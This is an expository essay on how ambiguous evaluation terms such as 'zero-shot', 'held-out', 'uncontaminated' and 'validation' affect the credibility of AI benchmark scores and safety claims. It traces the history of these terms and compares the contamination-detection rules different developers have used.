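# Loose evaluation terms and the credibility of AI safety claims

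## What an evaluation claim says and how readers rely on its terms

AI developers test their models before release and publish the scores, usually with a brief description of the test conditions. Much of what outsiders know about a model's abilities and dangers comes from these scores. The description matters because the same score can mean very different things under different conditions. Three common terms in these descriptions are "zero-shot", "held-out" and "uncontaminated". A developer might typically write, "The model scores 62% zero-shot on a held-out, uncontaminated test."

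### The sentence, word by word

Most readers will take "62%" as the share of test items that the model got right. To judge how far they can rely on that score, they would also need to know how many items there were, whether the model had one attempt at each item or several, and who or what graded the answers. The number of items matters because the margin of error from chance alone is nearly ten points on either side of the score with 100 items, but about three with 1,000.

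"The model" can be ambiguous, since a developer may test several versions, with safety filters on or off, and release only one. The "test" is normally a benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Even when a report names the benchmark, readers cannot be sure which questions the model answered. OpenAI's report on its o3 model includes a score on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI had changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make them harder and more realistic. The changed version may well be a better test, but its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the original.

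Readers take "zero-shot" to mean that the model got no examples of how to do the task. They can be fairly sure that the prompt contained none, but authors differ on whether the term also rules out examples in training. "Held-out" suggests that someone kept the test separate from the model's development, but it doesn't specify whether they held back single questions or whole kinds of task, or from whom. "Uncontaminated" suggests that the training data contained neither the test items nor anything similar enough to raise the score. A reader who accepts all three terms will conclude that the model would do about as well on new problems of the same kind.

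The number alone cannot support that conclusion. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the situation to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other after seeing the answer key. On their account a score depends jointly on at least five things:

- the model;
- the harness, which is the software that runs the test;
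- the effort that went into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, examples and extra training that bring out a model's best;
- the population from which the items come;
- the contamination status.

Developers, they write, currently publish the model and the score.

### Training, tuning and test sets

In machine learning, the standard way to show that a model will do well on new problems is to split the data into three parts. Researchers fit the model to the training set. They use the tuning set, which most of the field calls the "validation set", to choose among versions of the model, for instance to decide how large it should be or when to stop training. They measure the finished version on the test set, ideally once.

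Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, calls a score on the training set "almost meaningless", because a sufficiently complex model can learn the entire set without capturing anything general. In the extreme case, a program that only stores every training question with its answer scores 100% on those questions and has to guess at all others.

The need for a separate tuning set is less obvious. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60%, on the same 200 items. Chance spreads the scores with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best of the 20 will on average score about 66%, more than six points too high. Picking the winner inflates the score even though no version saw a test item in training, and on fresh items the winner will average 60%. Real versions tend to miss the same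 items, which shrinks the effect. Lones extends the point to public benchmarks: even if every team uses the test set only once, the research community uses it many times, and the top entry becomes increasingly likely to be one that happens to suit that set.

All this assumes that one party controls both the training set and the test set. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, explain that the designer of an evaluation generally specified both before developers trained language models on data from across the web. Now the developer chooses the training data and often keeps it secret, while someone else writes the test and often publishes it. Zhang and colleagues define train-test overlap as the extent to which the test data appears in the training data, and they give three ways it arises. Web crawlers pick up benchmarks from public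 sites such as GitHub. Test writers build items from material that was already public, as with SQuAD, a reading benchmark that draws on Wikipedia. Evaluators also send test questions to a model through the developer's own service, which may store them and train later models on them, so running a test can compromise it for those models.

Researchers who called a test set "held-out" used to be describing a split they had made themselves, but someone who says it of a large language model today is often expressing a belief about training data they have never inspected. Keeping the test set private helps, but Angulo and colleagues argue that it closes only one of five routes by which information about the answers can reach a model. One of the remaining routes doesn't involve training, since a model with web access can search for the answers during the test.

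### Model reports, safety claims and the people who use them

Scores reach the public mainly through model reports, also called "system cards" or "model cards". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes them as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for a newly deployed model. They contain safety claims, which are statements that a model behaves acceptably or lacks a dangerous ability, based at least partly on test results. A typical argument starts from a threat, such as a novice seeking help with a biological weapon. The developer picks a benchmark on which any model able to give that help should do well, decides how low a score would rule the ability out, runs the test, and concludes that the model lacks the ability.

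For a claim like this, it matters whether a loose term makes a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Contamination, where test items appear in the training data, raises a knowledge score and so tends to make a model look more dangerous. Weak elicitation lowers the score, and a low zero-shot result may reflect only how little effort went into drawing out what the model knows. Contamination has the opposite effect on tests of behaviour. A model trained on the exact requests in a refusal test may refuse those but comply with others, so it will look safer than it is. Readers therefore cannot correct for these problems by adjusting every score in the same direction.

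Regulators now rely on these documents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations. A provider that signs gives the AI Office a model report with all relevant test results, an account of the scoring and elicitation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code's glossary lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that an evaluation is sound.

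Under the same Code, a benchmark score can also determine how much further scrutiny a model gets. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model if, among other conditions, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are at most negligibly higher. The provider then no longer has to bring in independent external evaluators. Suppose the reference model had been trained on the benchmark and scored 70%, but would have scored 55% without that training. A new model that scored 68% without having been trained on the benchmark would meet the benchmark condition despite being much more capable. The Code also requires a safety margin for measurement error and the absence of other reasonable grounds for concern. Those conditions could keep the new model from qualifying if someone knew about the contamination.

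California has gone further and made some disclosure compulsory. Senate Bill 53 was signed on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), the largest developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they deploy a new frontier model. They can do this in a system card. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. Terms with several accepted meanings make this rule harder to apply. A developer who had used "held-out" in a narrow sense would have a decent argument for good faith, whatever readers took the word to mean.

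Outside evaluators depend on the same vocabulary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for third parties who run existing benchmarks. It advises them to check whether others have already reported results on the same benchmark, so an evaluator who follows it relies on whatever the earlier authors meant by their terms. Customers usually have less information. Angulo and colleagues note that models are deployed on the basis of claimed performance, and that such claims already inform decisions about patients, defendants and job or loan applicants.

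Other researchers try to beat published scores. Lones gives the example of a paper that calls its model better because it reaches 95% and earlier work reported 94%. But the two teams may have split the data differently, or one may have tuned its model while the other kept the default settings. Lones recommends rebuilding and retesting both models, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial model.

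### Three different faults

When critics call an evaluation term loose, they may have any of three complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

A term in an evaluation claim may have several accepted meanings. *RAID* (2026), a paper on forecasting sales for products with no sales history, calls its method "zero-shot". It acknowledges that one component, a language model that encodes product descriptions, had probably seen descriptions of Amazon products in training, but defends the label because this component never had access to the sales figures. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses a different test. It holds that an evaluation is no longer genuinely zero-shot once a benchmark's practice examples are in the training data, and it treats the presence of the test items themselves as a separate and more severe problem. A stricter reader might require that the model had never encountered the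 products at all, and would reject the label in *RAID*. None of these uses is wrong, but an author can avoid the ambiguity by adding a clause that states which meaning is intended.

The author may also have used the term wrongly. If the prompt contained five worked examples, the score is not zero-shot under any definition, and the author should correct it. Some cases fall between ambiguity and error. The team that picked the best of 20 versions by test score never trained on the test items, so a generous reader might accept "held-out". Lones would not, because on his account a test set used to choose a model has become part of the training process.

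The remaining complaint is that nobody outside the developer can check these claims. Even if a developer defines "uncontaminated" carefully and the claim is true, readers cannot verify it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. Angulo and colleagues suggest that evaluators who cannot establish a model's contamination status should write "unknown", and their disclosure form accepts that as a valid entry. For details too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the model report. Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such institutes, so someone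 outside the developer can sometimes check a claim that the public cannot.

### Checklists, completeness and comparability

Medicine faced a similar problem with reports of clinical trials, and one of its answers was a checklist of items that every report must state. The best-known such checklist is CONSORT, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a precedent for STREAM, their own list of 28 questions for model reports that cover chemical and biological benchmarks. The topics include the number of test items, the exact model version, the elicitation techniques and the uncertainty of the scores. As worded in the summary list, none of the questions is about whether the test items appeared in the model's training data. McCaslin and colleagues also note that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting and not the quality of the evaluations, which limits what a good mark on the list can show.

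Completeness of reporting is easy to confuse with comparability. Completeness is the share of applicable checklist items that a report states adequately, so a report that adequately states 21 of 28 applicable items is 75% complete. Two results are comparable if they measure the same thing closely enough for a reader to set them side by side. Suppose two model reports answer every question on a checklist. One developer gave its model five worked examples and graded the answers by hand, while the other gave no examples and used an automatic grader. Both reports are 100% complete, which lets the reader see that their scores are not comparable. A study that finds fuller reports after a journal adopts a checklist therefore does not show that the results have become more comparable.

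Whether results are comparable also depends on the reader's question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders for all models, but allows prompts and settings to differ. Identical prompts suit a study of how a particular prompt performs. An evaluator who wants to measure the most each model can do may need a different prompt for each, because a model's results on a prompt that works badly for it are poor evidence of its abilities.

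Completeness can be hard to measure reliably, even though it seems to require only counting and so looks like the easier of the two to measure. Angulo and colleagues had two coders from outside their design team apply a disclosure instrument to 29 AI documents. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for individual questions ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21, whereas a single coder who repeated the exercise agreed with their own earlier answers at 0.84. The two coders disagreed mostly about whether a question applied to a document, and much less about what the document stated.

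## How "zero-shot" and "held-out" came to have several meanings

"Zero-shot" originally described a model's training data. Today, people who apply the term to a language model usually mean that the prompt contained no worked examples. The older meaning is still in use, as are several in between.

### Classes missing from the training set

The idea behind "zero-shot" is slightly older than the name. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, wanted a program to sort documents into categories "without the need for any labeled data", as people can because they know what the category names mean. Their program found the Wikipedia articles most closely related to a document and to each category name, then picked the name whose articles best matched the document's. They called this "dataless classification". When sorting posts between pairs of internet newsgroups,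 it was right 85% of the time, compared with 72% for a conventional classifier trained on ten labelled documents. The method still used plenty of data, including Wikipedia, and the researchers rewrote some category names by hand, such as expanding "mac" to "macintosh apple".

At the same conference, *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) proposed giving a learner "a specification for a learning problem before attempting to solve it", with few examples or none. According to Wikipedia's article *Zero-shot learning*, the term "zero-shot learning" first appeared a year later, as a play on "one-shot learning", an established term in computer vision.

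Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009) introduced the term "zero-shot learning" in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, a paper about reading brain scans. They wanted to build a classifier that "must predict novel values of Y that were omitted from the training set", where Y stands for the possible classes. They had scans of nine people thinking about 60 different words. They trained the classifier on the scans for 58 words, then gave it the scan for each of the other two and had it choose between those two words. Over all 1,770 possible pairs, it chose correctly 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

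The classifier could do this because it used each scan to predict the answers to 218 questions about the object, such as whether it is man-made and whether a person can hold it, and then chose the word whose known answers fitted best. Online workers had supplied those answers for all 60 words, including the two left out. "Zero" therefore referred only to training scans, since the classifier had a detailed description of both left-out words.

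### Unseen classes that pre-training had covered

Image researchers adopted this definition, but their training had more than one stage. They usually started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used it to turn each picture into a list of numerical features. They then trained their own method on those features, leaving some classes out.

Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Zero-Shot Learning* that many of the test classes had already appeared in the network's pre-training data. They argued that pre-training is part of the training procedure, so the overlap "would violate the zero-shot learning conditions". They created new splits with the same number of test classes, none of them among the 1,000 ImageNet categories used for pre-training, and ran 13 methods on the old and new splits.

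On AWA1, a set of animal photographs in which most of the old test classes overlapped with ImageNet, average accuracy across the 13 methods fell from 69.8% to 53.3%. One method, SAE, fell from first place at 80.6% to ninth at 53.0%. On CUB, a set of bird photographs with much less overlap, the average fell only from 45.3% to 44.5%. Some of the fall on AWA1 may have come from harder test classes, and CUB is only a partial check on that because its bird species differ less from one another than AWA1's animals do. Even so, anyone who had picked a method by its old "zero-shot" score could easily have picked the wrong one.

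Other researchers soon began to qualify the term. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports 85.81% on the old split of the animal photographs, but calls its high scores on older splits "inconclusive in the strictest definition of zero-shot learning". The same overlap turned up in video research. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) adds "true" to the term and proposes removing every test class that closely resembles a pre-training class in name or appearance.

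Splitting the classes properly doesn't guarantee a good test, either. *On Zero-Shot Recognition of Generic Objects* (Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi, 2019) found flaws in the standard ImageNet zero-shot benchmark that made methods look worse than they were, and a bias that let a trivial solution succeed.

Researchers also disagree about whether the names of the missing classes may appear in training. *EZ-HOI* (2024) is about detecting interactions between people and objects, such as riding a bicycle. In what it calls the standard zero-shot setting, developers may use the names of the unseen interactions during training. Work that forbids this goes by other labels, including "open-vocabulary" detection.

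"Zero-shot" also came to have two meanings in text classification. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, complained that "chaotic experiments" had made progress hard to judge. Most earlier studies trained a classifier on some of the labels in a dataset and tested it on all of them. Yin and colleagues added a stricter version, closer to dataless classification, in which the classifier "never sees Y-specific labeled data in its model development", where Y is the set of labels. But their benchmark supplies a tuning set for both versions, with labelled examples of all ten news and discussion topics. A team that used this set to choose between models would break the stricter definition even if it trained on no labelled documents.

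### From missing classes to bare prompts

Large language models made a new kind of test possible, in which a model attempts a task described in words, with or without a few solved examples, and without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 this way and named the conditions by the number of examples in the prompt. "Few-shot" typically meant 10 to 100 examples, "one-shot" meant one, and "zero-shot" meant that "no demonstrations are allowed", so the model got only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

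In a footnote, Brown and colleagues explain that some people had used "zero-shot transfer" for any test in which the model's weights stayed fixed, even if the prompt included examples. They called that usage "potentially ambiguous" and instead defined their terms by the number of examples in the prompt. They also wrote that these terms were "intended to remain agnostic" about whether the model learns a task on the spot or recognises patterns from its training. Their definition therefore deliberately left out the question that had mattered most to Palatucci and Xian. Brown and colleagues investigated overlap between GPT-3's training data and its tests separately.

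This became the usual sense for language models. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot by the number of "task-specific input-output examples" in the prompt.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) gave "zero-shot" a further sense. The paper introduced CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. It acknowledges that the term usually refers to unseen object categories, but uses it "in a broader sense", for "generalization to unseen datasets". CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, which matched a well-known network trained on all of them.

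Xian and colleagues would probably not have accepted this as zero-shot. CLIP's developers gathered its training data using search terms that covered every entry in WordNet, the dictionary-like database from which ImageNet takes its categories. The training data therefore very likely included captioned pictures of the test classes. CLIP did much worse where such coverage was missing. It could be close to guessing on unusual tasks such as judging the distance to the nearest car. It scored 88% on handwritten digits, below a very simple classifier working from raw pixels, and a search of the training data found almost no similar images. A good zero-shot score in this sense is evidence that a model can do without a dataset's own training examples, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will do on subjects its training data did not cover.

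### What instruction tuning adds

Most of today's language models also go through instruction tuning, further training on tasks written as instructions with correct answers. The prompt sense of "zero-shot" can mislead most here, because a model can be trained on thousands of worked examples even when the test prompt contains none.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, were careful about which tasks they counted as unseen. They tuned a model called FLAN on 62 datasets, with up to 30,000 training examples from each, and sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. To test FLAN on entailment, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they removed every entailment dataset from the tuning data, along with the paraphrase datasets because the two tasks were so similar. Each cluster they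 tested needed a separately tuned model. They note that some earlier work had counted a task as unseen as long as the same dataset was absent from training.

If FLAN's tuning data had included tens of thousands of entailment problems, testing it on entailment with an instruction and no examples would still be zero-shot in the GPT-3 sense, but the model would have had far more practice than GPT-3 ever got from a few-shot prompt. Researchers now call the presence of such examples in training data "task contamination".

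Even the careful version leaves room for argument. Wei and colleagues kept the held-out clusters out of instruction tuning, but they did not claim that the web pages used in pre-training were free of those tasks. They also found that average scores on the held-out clusters generally rose as they added other clusters to the tuning data. This was the purpose of the method, but it means the result depends on how closely the remaining tasks resemble the held-out cluster.

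Labelled examples can also affect a zero-shot score without entering either the prompt or the training data. Wei and colleagues report that FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For each dataset in that comparison, they used the instruction wording that had scored best on a labelled tuning set, where one was available. They also report averages over all the wordings, which better reflect what an ordinary user would get. CLIP's developers also admit that they "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets", often containing thousands of examples, while building the model. They call this "unrealistic for true zero-shot scenarios". Better wording and averaging over 80 prompts together raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost five points.

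### Held out at what level, and from whom

"Held-out" hasn't changed its meaning in the same way, but readers have always had to work out what was withheld and from whom.

"Held-out" tests differ in what they keep out of training. Palatucci and colleagues held out all the scans for a word, and Wei and colleagues held out whole types of task. Many studies hold out single items, which can make a test much easier than it sounds. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 short recordings of brain activity from 30 people. A random split of the recordings puts some from nearly every person in both the training set and the test set. The model can then benefit from quirks of the individuals it trained on, and its score shows how it would do on new recordings from those same people. A hospital that wants to use the model on new patients needs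 a test that holds out people. If the model will be used at another hospital, the test should hold out hospitals too.

All these tests are "held-out". Baygin and colleagues add that repeating the random split many times doesn't help, because it can produce a very stable estimate of the wrong quantity. However often the split is repeated, the 600 recordings provide only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people.

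In medicine, an "external" test uses data unrelated to the training data, but researchers also disagree about whether data from patients treated later at the same hospital qualify. Walston, Seki and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*, report that several guidelines count such data as external. A reader who took "external" to mean data from another hospital would expect too much from such a test.

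The meaning of "held-out" also depends on who was unable to use the material. Developers can read a test's questions every day even if the test is absent from the training data. They might notice that the model fails at chemistry arithmetic, write more training problems of that kind, and improve its score without copying any items. If the developers have never looked at the test but anyone can download it, the items may have entered the training data through a web crawl. Under the strictest arrangement, the test's owner keeps the questions secret, but Zhang and colleagues explained that sending them through a developer's own service can still expose them.

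### Why using a held-out set repeatedly inflates the score

How often the developers used the set also matters. In the earlier example, picking the best of 20 equally good versions added more than six points to the score.

The size of the effect depends on the number of versions and the length of the test. If *p* is the true accuracy and *n* the number of items, the average inflation is roughly *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *c* is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. With a true accuracy of 60% throughout, the winner's average score comes out as follows:

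| Items in the test | Best of 2 versions | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62.0% | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| 1,000 | 60.9% | 62.4% | 63.9% |
| 5,000 | 60.4% | 61.1% | 61.7% |

A large test gives a lot of protection, while going from ten versions to 100 does less damage than one might expect.

The table, like the earlier example, assumes that luck affects each version separately. If the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large. When some versions really are better, part of the winner's lead will remain on new questions.

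Xian and colleagues show how large the effect can be. When they tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 76.3% for a method called SSE on the animal photographs, they got 64.9%. When they adjusted its settings on the test set, they got 73.8%, almost nine points higher but still below the published figure. The gain may not be all chance, since settings that suit one group of animals may work less well for another. But a reader who saw only "73.8% on held-out classes" couldn't tell how the researchers had chosen the settings.

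Baygin and colleagues are as strict as Lones about such cases and would reserve the word "test" for data that "play no role in model development".

### "Validation" in machine learning and in medicine

Machine learning already had a word for data used to choose between versions. Unfortunately, medicine used the same word for the final test.

Walston and colleagues trace the machine-learning terms to Brian Ripley's 1996 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Neural Networks*. Ripley's definitions match the three-way split described earlier. He uses a training set "to fit the parameters of the classifier", a validation set "to tune the parameters", and a test set "only to assess the performance of a fully-specified classifier". Walston and colleagues credit him with clearly setting out what was already common practice.

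In medical research, "validation" meant checking a finished model or diagnostic tool without changing it. TRIPOD, a 2015 reporting guideline for prediction models, places "validation" after "development". In TRIPOD's terms, an engineer's validation set therefore belongs to development, and the engineer's test set is used for validation.

In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* on an algorithm that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They followed the medical convention, calling the data for adjusting the model the "tuning set" and the data for the final test the "validation set". Most of them were AI specialists who, according to Walston and colleagues, use the engineering terms in other journals. When Voets and colleagues tried to reproduce the work in 2019, they went back to the engineering terms, "validation set" and "test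 set" respectively, and told readers about the change. Chilamkurthy and colleagues also followed the medical convention in *The Lancet* in 2018, although they too had used engineering terms elsewhere.

Proposals to fix the problem differed. In 2019 Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues recommended calling the final test set the "validation test set", which at least includes the word each field uses. CLAIM, a 2020 checklist for AI in medical imaging, used the engineers' terms and added an explanation in brackets: "training, validation ('tuning'), and testing". Elsewhere it uses "validation or testing" so that readers from both fields will recognise their own term, but this phrase combines two stages that an engineer would want to keep separate.

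TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 successor to TRIPOD, replaces "validation" with "evaluation" as the name for the final check, which is probably the cleaner solution. According to Walston and colleagues' comparison, however, it still uses "development" for both fitting and tuning, so researchers need another term to separate the two. Walston and colleagues recommend the engineering terms, with "tuning set" as an alternative to "validation set". They also want every study to define its terms, which is sensible because no standard had been generally accepted.

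"Validation" is also ambiguous within engineering. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts and test on each in turn, and Walston and colleagues observe that these parts often serve as test sets. Baygin and colleagues use "model validation" for the whole process of estimating performance on new data.

### Whether context settles the meaning

Leaving these terms undefined can reasonably be defended, because specialists usually know which sense a colleague has in mind. If a table has columns for "zero-shot" and "five-shot", the terms refer to the number of examples in the prompt. In a paper about identifying words from brain scans when those words were missing from the training data, "zero-shot" refers to the missing classes. Defining familiar terms every time would make papers longer and help only a few readers.

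The *JAMA* study is a good test of this defence, because many of its likely readers would have learned opposite meanings of "validation". Context did help anyone who read the whole paper, because it also mentioned a tuning set, so the validation set had to be something else. The team that reproduced the study worked this out. Walston and colleagues warn that readers may be confused, but they don't document anyone who drew a wrong conclusion as a result.

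Someone who saw only the sentence reporting accuracy on the "validation set", perhaps in a review or a news story, would have found it harder to tell which sense was meant. The paper was about deep learning and most of its authors were AI specialists, which suggested the engineering sense, while only the journal suggested the medical one. Walston and colleagues note that people writing reviews have to interpret each study's terms and then choose their own, so a mistake there would reach readers who never see the original.

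An engineer who mistook the *JAMA* validation set for a tuning set would have been too sceptical of a proper test, while a doctor who reads "validation accuracy" in an engineering paper as the final result may trust a number inflated by model selection.

Context is a less reliable guide to the meaning of "zero-shot" than the defence assumes. *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024) reviews language models, but it defines the term by "unseen classes" rather than in the expected prompt sense. Its example is a bird classifier that can identify new species. *A Zero-Shot Classification Approach for a Word-Guessing Challenge* (2022) first uses the term for methods that need "no further training or fine-tuning" and then, in the same paragraph, for tasks with labelled data for only some of the classes.

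Even when the context makes clear that an author uses "zero-shot" to mean a prompt without examples, the reader learns nothing about the training data. Only the developer can supply that information. The table below shows what readers can infer from each sense.

| Term and sense | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero-shot": missing classes (Palatucci and colleagues) | Labelled examples of the tested classes in the training set | Names and descriptions of the classes; examples in any earlier pre-training |
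| "Zero-shot": missing classes, counting pre-training (Xian and colleagues) | Labelled examples of the tested classes at either stage | Names, descriptions and similar classes |
| "Zero-shot": no labelled data for the task (Chang and colleagues; the stricter version in Yin and colleagues) | Labelled examples of any class in the task | General text about the same subjects |
| "Zero-shot": new dataset (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*) | Training on that dataset's labelled examples | Other examples of the same classes; use of labelled items to guide development |
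| "Zero-shot" or "held-out": new type of task (Wei and colleagues) | Instruction tuning on any dataset of that type | Examples in pre-training; choice of prompt with labelled items |
| "Zero-shot": bare prompt (Brown and colleagues) | Worked examples in the prompt | Everything about training |
| "Held-out": single items | Training on those items | Other items from the same people or sources; repeated use of the scores |
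| "Held-out": people, hospitals or other groups (Baygin and colleagues) | Training on anything from the tested groups | Repeated use of the scores |
| "Held-out": from the developers | Choosing or adjusting the model by its test results | Test items that entered the training data unnoticed |
| "Held-out": secret from everyone but the owner | Copies of the test on public websites | Similar public material; exposure when the owner runs the test; number of attempts |
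| "Held-out": used once | Inflation from picking the best of several versions | Overlap with the training data |
| "Validation set" in machine learning | Fitting the model to those items | How far selection inflated the score |
| "Validation set" in medicine | Fitting or tuning the model on those items | Whether the patients came from another place or time |

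## How a test is judged to be uncontaminated

Someone who calls a test "uncontaminated" usually relies on one of three grounds, none of which shows everything that readers take the word to mean. The developer may have searched the training data for the test items and removed any matches, which can show that certain strings of words are missing from the data searched. The items may date from after the developer stopped collecting training data, which can rule out copying if they really are new. Or the test's owner may have kept it private, which makes copying unlikely.

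### What a model can have seen

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) points out that the field has no agreed definition of contamination. One disagreement is about how closely the training data has to match the test. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds. Exact contamination means that a test item also appears in the training data. Syntactic contamination means that the training data contains a test item with its form changed, for example by new punctuation, synonyms or a rephrasing that keeps the meaning. The paper counts both as contamination, but acknowledges that researchers still debate the second, because it is hard to tell whether a model that answers a reworded question is remembering or reasoning.

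Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, sort cases by what the model saw instead:

- **Guidelines.** The model saw the instructions written for the people who labelled the data, which often include worked examples.
- **Text.** The model saw the passages behind the questions, such as Wikipedia articles, but not the answers.
- **Answers.** The model saw the labels. If they belong to the test set, Sainz and colleagues consider the experiment completely invalid. If they belong to the benchmark's training or tuning set, the score is still comparable with those of other models that used the same data, but the developer can no longer call it zero-shot.

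Developers don't always follow that last rule. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a search for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that comes with its own training questions. The search counted only matches with the test questions, so any copies of the training questions could stay in the data. The report lists its GSM8K results as "0-shot", which is correct if the term describes the prompt, but Sainz and colleagues would reject it if the training questions and their answers were still in the data.

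### Search rules from GPT-3 to Llama 2

Most searches for contamination look for runs of consecutive words, called "n-grams", that a test item shares with the training data. An 8-gram, for example, is a run of eight words. Developers can delete the matching documents before training, or flag the matching test items afterward and recalculate the score without them. GPT-3's developers meant to delete the matches, but according to Sainz and colleagues, a bug in their filtering script left several benchmarks in the training data.

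Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, set out how the rules for flagging test items differed between developers.

To check GPT-3's benchmarks for contamination, Brown and colleagues converted all text to lower case and removed the punctuation. They then flagged any benchmark item that shared a run of words with the training data, using a run length of between 8 and 13 words for each benchmark. This flagged around 90% of the items in DROP and PIQA.

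Google's rule for PaLM was much harder to trigger. It flagged a test item only if more than 70% of the item's overlapping eight-word sequences appeared in the training data.

OpenAI changed its method for GPT-4. It drew three random 50-character strings from each test item and flagged the item if any of them appeared in the training data. Singh and colleagues cite this change as a sign that even a single research group had not settled on a rule.

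To check for contamination in Llama 2's tests, Meta searched for runs of at least ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that a test item shared with the training data. It extended each match as far as possible, allowing up to four tokens to differ. An item's score was the percentage of its tokens that these matches covered. Meta reported results with cutoffs of 80% and 20%.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a test question is 40 words long and its first 20 words appear verbatim in the training data. For simplicity, assume each word has five letters and counts as one token.

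| Rule | Result for the item | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with 13-word runs | Eight shared runs, where one is enough | Contaminated |
| PaLM | 13 of 33 eight-word runs match, or 39% | Clean |
| GPT-4 | Each string has a 37% chance of falling inside the copied half | Contaminated about three times in four |
| Llama 2, line at 80% | About half the tokens match | Clean |
| Llama 2, line at 20% | About half the tokens match | Contaminated |

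The right verdict depends on what the copied half contains. If that half is a famous quotation that the question asks about, the model has probably gained little. If it is the question itself and the other half only lists the answer options, the model may have seen the solution.

All these rules can miss a lightly edited copy of a test question. If someone changes every thirteenth word, no run of 13 words matches the original, although more than 90% of the text is the same. The rules also miss most semantic duplicates, which give the solution in different words.

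### What developers used in 2025 and 2026

Developers had still not agreed on a rule for judging whether a test is uncontaminated. Most searched for runs of text that appeared in both the test and the training data, but they disagreed about how much of a test item had to match for it to count as contaminated.

Some papers treat a single run of shared tokens as enough to flag an overlap. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work in a computer terminal, flags a training task if its description shares any 13 consecutive tokens with the description of a test task. It reports 0% overlap for its own training set, but that figure covers only the task descriptions, not the underlying model's pre-training text. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a paper on computer-generated textbooks, also uses runs of 13 and counts each Chinese character as half a word. It calls its counts "upper bounds on true test-item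 leakage" because many partial matches are harmless. It also says that the check does not rule out paraphrases, so the counts are upper bounds only on word-for-word copying.

Other checks require nearly the whole test item to match. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a model that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs. For problems in ordinary language, the decontamination step automatically removes a training example only if its full problem statement matches a test problem exactly, apart from differences such as formatting. Approximate matches go to manual review.

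*K2-Horizon* describes an intermediate method. The software looks for a shared run of eight tokens and extends the match token by token. It then scores the overlap between 0 and 1, giving rare phrases more weight than common ones, and the developers delete any document that scores 0.85 or higher. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a set of Arabic-centred models, describes a search with the same software and a threshold of 0.8.

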